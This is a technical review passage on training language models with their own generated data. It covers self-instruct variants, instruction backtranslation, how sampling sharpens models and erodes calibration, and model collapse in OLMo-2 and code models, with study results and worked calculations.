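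Zhao and colleagues tested only one size of model. *I-SHEEP* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) applied the same procedure to six sizes of Alibaba's Qwen-1.5 model. It used reset rounds, in which the latest model wrote and graded 10,000 examples and the researchers trained the original base model on those with high grades. The table gives scores on IFEval, which tests whether responses obey instructions that a program can check, such as a word limit, and on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions.

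| Parameters | IFEval, round 1 | IFEval, best round | TriviaQA, base model | TriviaQA, round 1 | TriviaQA, round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 billion | 15.5 | 16.3 (round 2) | 31.2 | 19.4 | 12.5 |
| 4 billion | 19.4 | 19.8 (round 2) | 41.0 | 38.9 | 35.4 |
| 7 billion | 28.5 | 30.1 (round 2) | 51.0 | 45.8 | 40.5 |
| 14 billion | 28.8 | 30.9 (round 2) | 57.7 | 56.8 | 55.3 |
| 32 billion | 33.5 | 36.4 (round 3) | 65.9 | 60.8 | 59.7 |
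| 72 billion | 35.7 | 44.6 (round 5) | 58.1 | 60.8 | 62.0 |

The larger models gained more from the process and kept improving for longer. On TriviaQA, every model except the largest fell below its starting point, and the smallest lost more than half its score. Each round restarted training from the same base model, so the further decline after round 1 must come from the data rather than from damage building up in the weights. Some of the lost points may be correct answers in a form that the scoring program didn't accept, because Liang and colleagues didn't separate these from wrong answers.

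The 72-billion-parameter model's improvement on TriviaQA is doubtful. It started with a lower score than the model less than half its size, which suggests that the test understated its ability. It also scored 71.3 after one round on its own unfiltered data, slightly more than the 70.0 it reached after six rounds with filtering.

Because each Qwen model wrote its own data, the experiment can't separate the effect of a better generator from that of a better learner. A larger model may also be better at grading, since the generation-verification gap varies with model size. Parameter counts from these studies also don't apply to newer models. Qwen3-4B, from 2025, has a tenth of Falcon's parameters but was already good at school mathematics before any further training.

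### Human-written text as the answer

GPT-3 made most of its errors in the outputs, so another approach is to have the model write only the instruction. In *Self-Alignment with Instruction Backtranslation*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2023) trained a copy of LLaMA on 3,200 human-written pairs of instructions and answers to predict the instruction from the answer. This copy then wrote instructions for about 502,000 passages from web pages, which served as the answers.

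The method keeps the model's invented facts, faulty arithmetic and garbled text out of the answers. It doesn't remove human mistakes in the web text, and a passage may not answer the instruction paired with it. One passage was a sports coaching firm's description of its own programme. LLaMA wrote an instruction for it in which the firm's owner asks for advice on what to put in materials for parents, but the passage contains no such advice.

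Training on these pairs without filtering them didn't make LLaMA better at following instructions, no matter how many Li and colleagues used, so they used LLaMA to pick out the good ones too. A copy trained on the 3,200 human-written pairs in the normal order graded every new pair. Li and colleagues then trained an improved copy on the pairs with the highest grades and used it to grade all the new pairs again. Only 41,821 got a high enough grade the second time, and adding these to the human-written pairs worked much better than training on the human-written pairs alone.

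The grading was far from accurate. One of the researchers judged 20% of the pairs in a 250-pair test set to be of high quality. The improved copy accepted 44% of these pairs and about 10% of the rest. Only 52% of the pairs it accepted were of high quality, but that was still much better than the 20% in the full test set.

The model still made mistakes of its own after training on better data. Li and colleagues present one wrong answer as an example of improved mathematical reasoning. The problem was to find the average speed of a man who runs a three-mile course twice, in 20 and 25 minutes. Before the web data were added, the model counted only one lap and answered 4 miles per hour. Afterwards it correctly worked out that he ran 6 miles in 45 minutes, but gave his speed as 13.33 miles per hour instead of 8.

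### Whether a stronger generator is always better

Li and colleagues also compared how quickly a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA improved with more data from different sources. They fitted the formula w = α log N + C, where N is the number of training examples and w is the percentage of comparisons in which GPT-4, OpenAI's strongest model at the time, preferred LLaMA's response to InstructGPT-003's. A higher α means extra examples help more. It was 1.99 for Alpaca and 5.40 for a version of Alpaca with answers written by GPT-4. This agrees with the rewritten-output test on GPT-3, although GPT-4 may have favoured responses that resembled its own.

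Li and colleagues used web passages that no model had written as the answers, and their data did better still, with an α of 6.95. LIMA, a set of 1,000 carefully chosen human-written examples, had an α of only 2.86, so human authorship alone doesn't explain the result.

In the Pythia experiment, by contrast, Pythia scored 33.4 after training on a cleaned version of Alpaca, slightly less than the 34.4 it got from GPT-3's data. The test may explain the difference, because ROUGE-L penalises extra words. Alpaca's outputs average about 44 words and GPT-3's about 19, while the answers in Super-NaturalInstructions average about six. The Alpaca dataset was also smaller.

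In *Stronger Models are Not Always Stronger Teachers for Instruction Tuning* (2024), Xu, Jiang and colleagues give the most direct evidence against always using the strongest generator. They had 19 open models answer the same 100,000 instructions and trained five base models, with 1.5 to 4 billion parameters, on each set of answers. GPT models then compared the trained models' responses with those of a reference model. Within a family, the largest generator was often not the best. Models trained on answers from the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 generally did better than those trained on answers from the 27-billion version, and the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 was a better generator than the 405-billion version.

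Xu and colleagues also trained a 4-billion-parameter model on a second set of instructions, with answers written by GPT-4 or one of six open models. The trained model won an average of 16.2% of its comparisons when Qwen2.5-72B wrote the answers, 14.9% with Gemma 2 9B, and 5.7% with GPT-4, the lowest of the seven. They suspect that GPT-4 came last because it wrote shorter answers, which the judges liked less. If so, the result mostly reflects the judges' preference for longer answers. GPT-4 also came last on the one benchmark of the two that adjusts for length, but the adjustment may be incomplete.

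For the differences within families, their explanation is compatibility. A small model may learn little from answers that are very unlike anything it would write. They measure this by the loss L, which is higher the less probable the small model finds the answers, and combine it with r, the average grade that a separate scoring model gives them:

CAR = r / (1 + 3L)

If two sets of answers get the same grade r but have losses of 1 and 2, the first scores r/4 and the second r/7. Ranking generators by this formula gave an average correlation of 0.89 with their ranking by actual results, but the grade alone, from the same scoring model, gave 0.87. Compatibility therefore adds little to the prediction beyond the quality of the answers.

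A different result gives some support for compatibility. Gemma 2 2B learned best from the answers of its own instruction-tuned version, ahead of every larger generator. Google had already instruction-tuned that version, so its answers contained more than the base model could have supplied, but they were probably close to the base model's style. InstructGPT-003 had the same advantage when it rewrote and improved the outputs for GPT-3, because OpenAI had built it from a GPT-3 model. A stronger generator from another model family might not have helped GPT-3 as much.

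## Why repeated self-training makes a model more certain of what it already believes

In 2022, Self-Instruct trained GPT-3 on its own output only once. When a developer repeats the process, a small shift in the model's probabilities in one round carries into the training data for the next. The shift depends partly on how the model samples its answers. If it samples each answer exactly in proportion to its probability, the next model's probabilities stay the same on average. If it gives its most probable answer more often than that, the next model assigns that answer an even higher probability, whether it is right or wrong. Researchers call this sharpening.

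### Sampling or always giving the favourite

In *Data Feedback Loops*, Taori and Hashimoto (2022) illustrate the difference with photographs of women who work in healthcare. The pictures don't show whether each woman is a nurse or a doctor, and people have labelled two thirds of the women as nurses. A classifier gets the most labels right by answering "nurse" every time. But if the next classifier is trained only on those answers, it gets no examples labelled "doctor".

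A classifier can instead sample its answers, labelling a random two thirds of the pictures "nurse" and the rest "doctor". It is then right only about 56% of the time, compared with 67% if it always answers "nurse", but the next classifier sees the same mixture of labels as the last one. For a language model, always choosing the most likely answer corresponds to temperature 0, and sampling corresponds to temperature 1. Wang and colleagues generated GPT-3's answers at temperature 0, so a second round would have started from data in which GPT-3's less likely answers were largely missing.

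### How far a bias can drift

Taori and Hashimoto call a training procedure consistently calibrated if the resulting model gives each kind of answer about as often as its training data do, whatever labels the data contain. The largest average gap between these two frequencies is δ. For a classifier that always gives the most likely answer, δ is at least 33 percentage points, because the classifier raises the share of nurses from 67% to 100%.

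They then consider a dataset that grows each round by m examples with human labels and k with labels from the latest model. The pictures keep coming from the same source, and each new model trains on everything collected so far. As long as δ doesn't grow with the dataset, the model's share of "nurse" answers always stays within this distance of the human share:

(m + k)/m × δ

The factor comes from a short calculation. Suppose the nurse share in the data settles at an excess of D above the human share. The model's excess is then at most D + δ. Each new batch combines m human labels, which have no excess, with k model labels, which have an excess of D + δ. The data stay at D only if the batch's average excess is also D. Solving k(D + δ)/(m + k) = D gives D = kδ/m, so the model's own excess is D + δ = (m + k)δ/m.

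With equal numbers of human and model labels (m = k), the limit is 2δ. With nine model labels for every human one (k = 9m), it is 10δ. If δ is 2 percentage points and the human share is 67%, the model's share can reach at most 71% in the first case and 87% in the second. With no human labels (m = 0), the theorem sets no limit. If each model trains only on the previous model's labels, an error of 2 points per round, always in the same direction, would take the share from 67% to 100% in 17 rounds.

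The drift can be much smaller than the limit. Taori and Hashimoto trained image classifiers for 90 rounds on a dataset of images, half of them dogs. The share of "dog" answers rose by 0.8 percentage points when models supplied 80% of the new labels, and by 0.3 points when they supplied half. These classifiers always gave their most probable label, but they behaved much like samplers. A network that fits its training data almost perfectly tends to reproduce the mixture of labels it saw on similar inputs, including arbitrary labels.

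### GPT-2 over 13 rounds

Taori and Hashimoto also ran a test on text. They fine-tuned the small version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, to complete 20,000 half-sentences taken from the web. In each round they added 5,000 more completions, 4,000 of them written by the model. These were reset rounds, so each one started training from the original GPT-2.

In one version of the experiment, the model generated text with nucleus sampling, or top-p, which draws only from the most probable tokens that together make up 90% of the probability. In the other, it used beam search, which keeps the ten most probable partial completions at each step to find the most probable full completion. Taori and Hashimoto had noticed that repetitive outputs contained many quotation marks, so they used the number of quotation marks as a rough measure of repetition.

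With nucleus sampling, the average number of quotation marks rose from 0.4 to 0.6 over 13 rounds. With beam search, it rose from 2.5 to 5.7, which is more than the theorem's limit. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because δ was estimated from the first model's calibration error, which can underestimate it, and beam search isn't guaranteed to be calibrated.

The share of toxic completions stayed at 14.5% with nucleus sampling and fell from about that level to 11.5% with beam search. Since 23% of the human completions were toxic, this drop moved the beam search completions further from the human ones. The loop strengthened a tendency towards milder text, just as it strengthened the tendency to repeat.

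If networks that fit their data closely behave like samplers, more training should make beam search more stable. Taori and Hashimoto trained GPT-2 for five times as long, and the final number of quotation marks fell from 5.7 to 0.8. But the longer training also raised perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts unseen text, from 32 to 599 before the first round of feedback, and it raised the share of short phrases that also appeared in the training data from 11% to 25%.

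### Exact samples change nothing on average

Taori and Hashimoto's theorem gives no guarantee when there are no new human data. But *Temperature, Not Knowledge* (Sumit, Jahan and Sadeque, 2026) points out that a model can train on exact samples of its own output without systematic drift.

Suppose a model gives the right answer to a question 70% of the time and a single wrong answer 30% of the time. Training adjusts the log-odds, the logarithm of the right answer's probability divided by the wrong one's. Training on a right answer pushes the log-odds up by an amount proportional to 0.3. Training on a wrong answer pushes them down by an amount proportional to 0.7, because the model gave that answer a lower probability. Right answers come up 70% of the time, so the average push is 0.7 × 0.3 − 0.3 × 0.7 = 0. The average is also zero for any number of answers, because it is the slope of the sum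 of all their probabilities, and that sum is always 1.

Even when the average change is zero, individual runs can drift by chance. Borkar (2025), in *A theoretical basis for model collapse in recursive training*, proves that if each model exactly fits a finite sample from the last one, with no outside data, every run ends with a model that always gives the same answer. The average over many runs doesn't change, so in the example about 70% of runs would end on the right answer and 30% on the wrong one. A steady supply of outside data, however small, prevents the model from settling permanently on one answer.

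The model's answers lose variety faster when fewer are sampled each round. The probability that two randomly drawn answers differ falls by an average of 1% per round with 100 samples and 10% per round with 10. *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar effect for gradual updates. The weights don't drift on average, but random noise in the updates still makes the model less varied on average, under a condition on how its entropy responds to them. In theory, this happens even if training pushes the model away from its own samples.

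In ordinary text, chance mostly removes rare words. Srivastava (2026), in *Richness Is Not Evenness*, fine-tuned GPT-2 on its own output for nine generations, sampling at temperature 1 without truncation. In 13,000 words of text, the last model used 24% fewer distinct words than the first. Yet frequent words became less dominant, and two words drawn at random were about half as likely to match. A model can therefore lose vocabulary without becoming more certain of its most common words.

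### What made Qwen sharper

Sumit and colleagues had Qwen3-1.7B answer 3,000 factual questions, trained it on those answers, and repeated this for five rounds. They carried the weights over from round to round and added no human data.

A model's entropy measures how spread out its probabilities are. It is 0 nats when one token is certain and 0.69 nats when the probability is split evenly between two tokens. Over four rounds, Qwen's average entropy per token fell from 0.293 to 0.117 nats. If each token were a choice between two options, this drop would correspond to the likelier option's probability rising from about 91.5% to 97.5%.

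Since exact samples cause no systematic drift, the researchers looked for places where their loop departed from exact sampling. They had used top-p sampling with a threshold of 95%, so whenever one token had a probability of 95% or more, Qwen always chose it. This happened at 73% of steps at the start and 90% after five rounds. Truncation therefore reinforces itself, because it makes the model sharper, and a sharper model has more steps where a single token reaches the threshold.

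They had also trained on each answer twice. During the second pass, an answer is no longer a sample from the current model, which has already moved towards it. Qwen wrote only one answer per question, so repetition pulled it towards whichever answer it had happened to give. Sumit and colleagues then removed each departure in turn:

| Change to the training loop | Entropy kept per round | Entropy left after four rounds |
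|---|---|---|
| None | 79.5% | 40% |
| No truncation | 85.6% | 54% |
| Two passes over half the answers | 88.1% | 60% |
| One pass over all the answers | 94.4% | 79% |
| One pass and no truncation | 100.3% | 101% |

Repetition reduced entropy more than truncation did. A single pass preserved more entropy partly because it involved less training, but two passes over half the answers took the same number of training steps as one pass over all of them and still preserved less. With neither repetition nor truncation, entropy stayed level, as the theory predicts, although this result comes from a single run.

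Truncation has a similar effect in reinforcement learning. In *A Sign Law for Entropy Drift under Sampler Mismatch in RLVR*, a 2026 paper on reinforcement learning with checkable answers, truncated samples pushed down the entropy of a 2-billion-parameter model, while the effect of exact samples was too small to distinguish from zero.

Nucleus sampling looked fairly stable in the GPT-2 experiment, even though it also excludes unlikely tokens. Taori and Hashimoto reset the weights each round, kept all the earlier human data and added more, whereas Sumit and colleagues did none of these things. Counting quotation marks would also fail to detect most of a drop in entropy.

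Some models can't sample exactly from their own probabilities. Masked diffusion language models, for example, save time by filling in several words at once. Suppose a gap is equally likely to contain "New York" or "San Diego". A model that draws both words independently will write "New Diego" or "San York" half the time. *Sampler Drift and Learning Error in Self-Distilled Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Han, 2026) shows that training on such output changes the next model even if that model learns the data perfectly.

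Han ran four rounds with one of these models, LLaDA-8B. The marker that should end an answer moved from about position 199 to position 47, and text continued after it. In the first round, imperfect learning contributed about as much to this error as the sampler did. This kind of error was rare in the original model, so sharpening alone would not have produced it.

### More confident but no more knowledgeable

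To see whether Qwen's knowledge had changed too, Sumit and colleagues gave it 600 multiple-choice questions and measured its confidence as the probability it assigned to the option it chose. Before any self-training, Qwen was badly overconfident, with an average confidence of 96.3% but only 57.3% of its answers right. The researchers corrected this by rescaling its probabilities, then applied the same correction after five rounds of self-training.

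Accuracy barely changed, from 57.3% to 56.7%, or about four questions. The chance that a randomly chosen right answer had higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one went from 71.1% to 70.4%, which is within the noise. But average confidence, after the original correction, now exceeded accuracy by about 5 percentage points.

Qwen's most confident answers also became less reliable. On the 20% of questions where it was most confident, accuracy fell from 86.7% to 80.0%, or from about 16 mistakes to 24 in 120 questions. Anyone who relied only on those answers would have seen 50% more mistakes, even though Qwen's overall accuracy was almost the same.

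A new rescaling each round can remove most of the excess confidence, and Sumit and colleagues could choose it without knowing the right answers. In general, though, rescaling can't restore the order in which a model ranks its answers, so it doesn't fix mistakes among the answers the model is surest of. Steady entropy didn't guarantee good calibration either, since the run with one pass and no truncation ended with confidence about 7 points too low. All these comparisons come from one small model that wrote short answers, and the effects may differ in larger models or longer texts.

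### How sharpening corrects one error and entrenches another

Sampling below temperature 1 sharpens a model even without truncation or repetition. A temperature of 0.8 raises probabilities to the power 1/0.8 = 1.25 before they are renormalized, which multiplies the log-odds between two answers by 1.25. If the next model reproduces the sampled data exactly and also samples at 0.8, the log-odds grow by the same factor again. After five rounds, they are 1.25⁵, or about 3.05, times as large.

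Suppose a model answers two questions, each with one right and one wrong answer. On the first, it gives the right answer a probability of 66.7%, or odds of 2 to 1. Five rounds of self-training raise the odds to 2^3.05, or about 8.3 to 1, and the probability to about 89%. On the second, the right answer starts at 40%, and the same five rounds lower it to about 22%.

| Probability of the right answer | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
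|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First question | 66.7% | 70.4% | 74.7% | 79.5% | 84.5% | 89.2% |
| Second question | 40.0% | 37.6% | 34.7% | 31.2% | 27.1% | 22.5% |

Sharpening therefore corrects the error on the first question but makes it worse on the second. A filter that favours right answers would improve both. The effect also speeds up, because sharpening multiplies the odds by a factor that grows with the odds. For the first question, this factor rises from 1.19 in the first round to 1.53 in the fifth.

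Most of this is not visible in the average accuracy over the two questions, which rises from 53% to 56% in five rounds, then falls back towards 50% if the process continues. The original model would have scored 50% at temperature 0, getting the first question right and the second wrong. Sharpening makes the model's sampled answers more and more like the ones the original model would have given at temperature 0.

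This idealised calculation assumes unlimited samples, perfect learning, only two possible answers and no influence of one question on another. For longer answers, applying a temperature to each token is not equivalent to applying it to the whole answer.

Goyal and Yadav (2026), in *When Should Self-Training Be Reversed?*, prove that training a model on its own probabilities raised to a power above 1 lowers a form of entropy. If the model's distribution is a bell curve, this sharpening narrows it, which improves the model when the curve is wider than the true one and makes it worse when the curve is already too narrow.

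Goyal and Yadav raise this as an objection to NEON, a method that briefly trains a model on its own samples and then moves its weights in the opposite direction. In the example above, this reversal would help on the second question but hurt on the first.

### When sharpening makes a model better

If a model usually rates right answers above wrong ones, a developer may want to sharpen it on purpose. Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, define sharpening as any process that shifts a model towards responses with a higher self-reward, a score for each response that comes entirely from the model. Their theory uses the simplest self-reward, the logarithm of the probability that the base model gives to the whole response. Other self-rewards include the model's own judgment of the response and how often its samples agree on an answer.

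Self-training alone cannot add information that a model lacks, but it can make existing information easier to reach. This is because a model can easily calculate the probability of a given response but may have trouble finding the most probable one. Suppose a model starts with word A 60% of the time and word B 40% of the time. After A, it is equally likely to continue in two ways, so each full response has a probability of 30%. After B, it continues in the same way 90% of the time, so that full response has a probability of 36%. If the model chooses the most probable word at each step, it starts with A and misses the most probable full response, which starts with B.

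One way to sharpen a model is to sample many responses to each prompt, keep the one with the highest self-reward and fine-tune the model on the responses kept. Huang and colleagues prove that once the highest-reward response to a prompt has a probability above 50%, choosing the most probable token at each step will produce it.

Reinforcement learning can use the self-reward directly, with a penalty of strength β for moving away from the base model. The ideal result is the base model's probabilities raised to the power 1 + 1/β and rescaled to sum to 1. With β = 4, the power is 1.25, which corresponds to a temperature of 0.8. *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) cites recent analyses that suggest the gains from reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks also come from sharpening, as probability concentrates on solutions that the base model already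 supported.

Fine-tuning on selected samples works only if the favourite response turns up among them. Huang and colleagues measure this with a coverage coefficient:

C = the average over prompts of 1 / (the base model's probability for its favourite response)

If the favourite has a probability of 10% on every prompt, C is 10, and 50 samples will include it at least once 99.5% of the time. At 1%, C is 100 and the chance drops to 39%. A few difficult prompts can dominate the average. With nine prompts at 50% and one at 0.1%, C is about 102.

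Huang and colleagues prove that, for the hardest sets of possible models, any method that only samples responses and reads their probabilities needs a number of samples at least proportional to C. Halving the share of prompts on which the method may fail quadruples this minimum. Reinforcement learning that deliberately explores unlikely responses can avoid this dependence on C, but the proof requires the models to have a suitable mathematical structure.

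C concerns the response that the model rates highest, which may be wrong. Sharpening produces right answers only if the base model gives them enough probability for sampling to find them and its self-reward ranks them above the wrong ones. If the self-reward ranks a wrong answer highest, good coverage only means that sharpening reaches that answer with fewer samples.

In the experiments, correct responses tended to have higher probabilities than wrong ones. Choosing the most probable of 50 samples was better than ordinary sampling at temperature 1 for every combination of model and task, though not always better than temperature 0. Huang and colleagues then trained Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini on responses chosen this way. Its accuracy rose by 19% relative to its original temperature-0 answers on competition mathematics, by 12% on a set of logic questions and by 2% on school mathematics. These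 figures somewhat overstate the benefit, because the researchers picked tasks on which selection had already looked promising and reported results from the best point in training.

More sampling sometimes made the results worse. Some base models were too poor at a task for their probabilities to be a useful guide. In other cases, the self-reward favoured short responses, because every extra token lowers the probability of the whole response. If each token has a probability of 90%, a 10-token response has a probability of 35% and a 100-token response about 0.003%. Choosing the most probable response can therefore discard the written reasoning that a model needs to solve a problem. With 50 samples, the models almost always produced at least one correct answer, so the problem was usually in choosing among the samples.

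*On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (2026) estimates how accurate a model must already be for self-training to help on logic puzzles about who is lying. Google's Gemma 3 models trained on preferences derived from their own checks. The 1-billion-parameter model's accuracy rose only from 7.8% to 8.4%, while the 4-billion-parameter model's rose by 31% in relative terms. The paper puts the minimum starting accuracy at about 30%, below which errors in the model's checking outweigh the useful signal. That threshold is approximate because it comes from only a few model sizes.

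## Repeated training without a check for correctness

Sharpening changes how often a model gives each of its answers. Repeated self-training can also reduce what the model can do, especially when nothing in the loop checks whether the output is correct. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (*Nature*, 2024), Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues found that training indiscriminately on model-written content causes model collapse, in which models irreversibly lose rare content. They found this in language models and in two simpler kinds of generative model.

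Gerstgrasser and colleagues replied the same year that a developer can prevent collapse by keeping the original human data and adding each round's data to it. Sumit and colleagues list this among the main remedies.

A simple example shows why keeping the earlier data limits the error. Suppose the model is a single number, the average of its training data, and it generates new data scattered around that number. The average of each new batch differs from that number by a random amount. If each batch replaces the last, these errors add up. After one human batch and ten model-written ones, the expected squared error is 11 times what it was after the human batch alone. If the model trains on all the batches so far, the eleventh batch moves the average by only an eleventh of that batch's error. The expected squared error is then 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/121, or about 1.56 times the original, and it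 stays below 1.65 times the original however many batches are added.

Accumulation protects less well against an error that is always in the same direction. If every model-written batch is too high by b, ten rounds of replacement raise the average by 10b. With accumulation, the average rises by b × (1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/11), or about 2b, and further rounds would raise it without limit, though more and more slowly. Many of a language model's factual mistakes and biases probably resemble this constant error more than the random one.

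### OLMo-2 and a billion tokens of its own text

Early studies of collapse mostly used small models and text generated without a particular prompt, while studies that reported improvement used strong models and carefully designed prompts and filters. Nakamura, Kiyomaru and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Mixed Outcomes of Self-Training*, combined a capable model with the simple procedure of the early studies. They used the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of OLMo-2 because its makers have published the pretraining data.

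In each round, the model wrote a billion tokens, starting either from nothing or from the first 3 or 64 tokens of a real document. Nakamura and colleagues then continued pretraining the model on this text and carried the weights over to the next round. The table shows the average score on six benchmarks.

| Parameters | Opening taken from real text | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
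| 7 billion | None | 59.9 | 59.5 | 58.9 | 58.6 |
| 7 billion | 3 tokens | 59.9 | 59.2 | 58.7 | 58.4 |
| 7 billion | 64 tokens | 59.9 | 59.8 | 59.5 | 59.0 |
| 13 billion | None | 65.3 | 64.5 | 64.2 | 63.6 |
| 13 billion | 3 tokens | 65.3 | 64.6 | 64.0 | 63.1 |
| 13 billion | 64 tokens | 65.3 | 64.0 | 63.9 | 63.6 |

The losses are small, but the average fell in every round of every run. Elsewhere the paper gives 59.7 instead of 59.5 for the smaller model's first round without an opening, so a difference of a few tenths means little. Most of the declines over three rounds are much larger.

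Without an opening, each model's score fell most on a benchmark that requires a written answer. The smaller model's score fell from 29.0 to 26.0 on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, but only from 59.8 to 59.4 on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions. The larger model's score fell by 2.7 points on DROP, which tests reasoning about a passage.

Perplexity on the original pretraining data also got worse over the three rounds, rising from 11.0 to 11.8 for the smaller model and from 9.6 to 10.2 for the larger one. The larger model's perplexity first fell to 9.3, but that improvement is doubtful because the paper's control experiment shows a slight rise, from 10.5 to 10.6, for what should be the same round.

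Nakamura and colleagues next tried a filter. They had the 7-billion-parameter model write three billion tokens, ranked the texts by the model's own perplexity and trained separately on each third. The average score was 59.8 with the most predictable third, 59.9 with the middle third and 59.5 with the least predictable, so none beat the original score of 59.9. Filtering may have reduced the first round's small loss, but perplexity on the pretraining data was slightly worse than without a filter. The test covered only one round, so it can't show whether a filter slows the decline.

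The training settings alone could have caused the losses, so the researchers also trained the original models on a billion tokens of real pretraining text. The paper reports that the smaller model's average rose to 66.3 with the corpus from OLMo-2's first stage of pretraining, which the model had already seen, and to 60.6 with Dolmino, the corpus for the second stage. The labels are probably swapped, since new material is much more likely to produce a gain as large as the first. The paper also gives the same perplexity for both, to three decimal places, which suggests a misprint. With either labelling, the smaller model improved after training on real text but not after training on its own. The control is less clear for the larger model, which scored 65.3 and 65.1 after real text and 64.5 after its own.

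Loss of diversity is another possible cause. Nakamura and colleagues converted each text into a vector representing its meaning and measured diversity as one minus the average similarity between vectors. Among the smaller model's runs, the one with 64-token openings ended with the least diverse text but the highest score, so they think low diversity is unlikely to be the main cause. Within most individual runs, however, diversity and scores fell together.

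The researchers put more weight on the quality of the text. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, compared OLMo-2's unprompted text with real pretraining text and chose which would make better training data. It chose OLMo-2's text in 10.8% of pairs in round 1 and in only 1.4% by round 3. OLMo-2's writing therefore seems to have deteriorated much faster than its benchmark scores.

Nakamura and colleagues conclude that decline is inherent in naive self-training and that reported improvements probably come from human-designed procedures that bring in outside information. Their results support the first conclusion, at least for three rounds with these models. They didn't test the second, because their experiment included no such procedure. In another study, Phi-3.5-mini improved after Huang and colleagues trained it on the responses it rated most probable, although they used correct answers to choose the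 tasks and the best point in training.

### Code models trained on their own programs

In *When AI Reviews Its Own Code*, Song, Cai and Zhao (2026) found far larger losses. They trained four code models for five rounds on programs the models had written. In each round, a model answered prompts from a fixed pool, a filter selected 5,000 of its programs, and they fine-tuned the model on those programs for 3,000 steps. In the unfiltered runs, they used whatever the model wrote.

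One test was HumanEval, a set of 164 Python problems. A program counts as correct only if it passes all the unit tests for its problem, which check its output on chosen inputs. Qwen2.5-Coder, a 1.5-billion-parameter model from Alibaba, solved 74 of the problems (45.1%) before self-training. After successive rounds of self-training without a filter, it solved 48, 28, 25, 23 and finally 8 (4.9%). On LiveCodeBench, which has harder problems from programming competitions, its score fell from 23.8% to 3.3% in the first round and reached zero by the fifth.

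Three of the filters used simple measurements. One kept programs that Python could compile, which shows that the code is grammatical. Another, which the paper calls the quality filter, required at least 50 tokens and limited repetition. For the third, the model wrote 20,000 programs, and Song and colleagues kept the quarter with the lowest perplexity. They also had the models judge their own programs. The table gives the percentage of problems solved after five rounds, first on HumanEval and then on MBPP, a set of introductory problems.

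| Model | Before | No filter | Compile | Quality | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SantaCoder (1.1 billion) | 19 / 35 | 8 / 3 | 9 / 4 | 7 / 8 | 9 / 5 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder (1.5 billion) | 45 / 70 | 5 / 8 | 10 / 15 | 10 / 12 | 11 / 11 |
| StarCoder2 (3 billion) | 32 / 60 | 13 / 19 | 10 / 8 | 10 / 11 | 10 / 13 |
| Code Llama (7 billion) | 33 / 44 | 18 / 24 | 19 / 12 | 12 / 14 | 16 / 21 |

Song and colleagues write that models collapse fastest without a filter. Qwen2.5-Coder's final scores fit this claim, but StarCoder2 did better on both tests without any of these filters, and so did Code Llama on MBPP. Even for Qwen2.5-Coder, the ranking of the filtered and unfiltered versions depends on the round. After round 1, it solved 48 HumanEval problems without a filter and 24 with the compile filter.

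Chance probably accounts for some of these differences. In a separate test, the researchers randomly reversed some of a filter's decisions. The model kept 23% of its original HumanEval score with no reversals, 4% with 5% of decisions reversed and 26% with 20% reversed. More mistakes by the filter are unlikely to have helped, so single runs like these can't rank the filters reliably.

None of the filters ran the programs against unit tests. The paper describes one set of data as "execution-filtered", but about 11% of its programs failed the execution check, so the term seems to mean "compile-filtered". The execution check itself was lenient, because it passed programs that stopped when they couldn't load a library. In a sample of 500 programs from the first compile-filtered round, 76% stopped for that reason and only 12% ran without an error. Some of that 12% may still have given wrong answers,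 which unit tests could have caught.

### Why weak filters didn't stop the decline

Song and colleagues point out that a filter has no effect once it is equally likely to accept anything the model writes. A filter that keeps only programs that compile therefore has less effect as more of the model's programs compile.

The filter shouldn't make the data less accurate, though, because a correct program almost always compiles. Suppose 10% of a model's programs are correct and the filter rejects 11% of all programs, every one of them wrong. The share of correct programs rises from 10% to 10/89, or 11.2%. A model that reproduced the filtered data exactly would improve slightly each round. The code models got much worse, so most of the damage must have come from how they learned from the data, which the filter doesn't affect.

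The other filters could themselves have done harm. Many correct solutions to introductory problems have fewer than 50 tokens, and the quality filter rejects them along with unfinished programs. A perplexity filter selects predictable code, which may be correct but may also be a stock pattern that ignores the task. Sumit and colleagues cite a 2025 proof that filtering by a model's confidence prevents collapse, but also a 2026 theoretical result by Qiao and colleagues that selection speeds up collapse when the selected data are biased.

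### Why one loop lost about a point and the other almost everything

Model size doesn't explain the difference between the two experiments, because Code Llama has as many parameters as the smaller OLMo-2 and still lost nearly half its HumanEval score. Resetting the weights doesn't explain it either. Nakamura and colleagues carried the weights over from round to round, and Song and colleagues seem to have done the same, since they count training steps cumulatively.

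If the programs averaged 500 tokens each, 5,000 of them would total 2.5 million tokens, 1/400 of what OLMo-2 wrote in each round. The programs also came from the same pool of prompts every time, whereas OLMo-2's text could be about anything.

The code models probably also trained on their data several times. Song and colleagues don't report the batch size, the number of programs the model processes in each step. With 5,000 programs, 3,000 steps would make about 5 passes for a batch of 8 and about 19 for a batch of 32. OLMo-2 appears to have trained on each token once.

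The training loss also suggests heavy repetition. In the last unfiltered round, Qwen2.5-Coder's loss was 0.04, which means it typically gave each token in its training data a probability of 96%. The model could have memorised the programs, or the programs could have become very repetitive. In Sumit and colleagues' factual-question loop, training a second time on the same answers sharpened the model more than truncated sampling did.

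A high learning rate, which makes each training step change the weights more, could have added to the damage. Nakamura and colleagues used peak rates of 0.00006 and 0.00009, and their control shows that the smaller model could learn from real text at the rate they used for it. Song and colleagues don't report their learning rates. Training the code models on correct human-written programs with the same settings would show how much of the damage came from the settings and how much from the models' own code.

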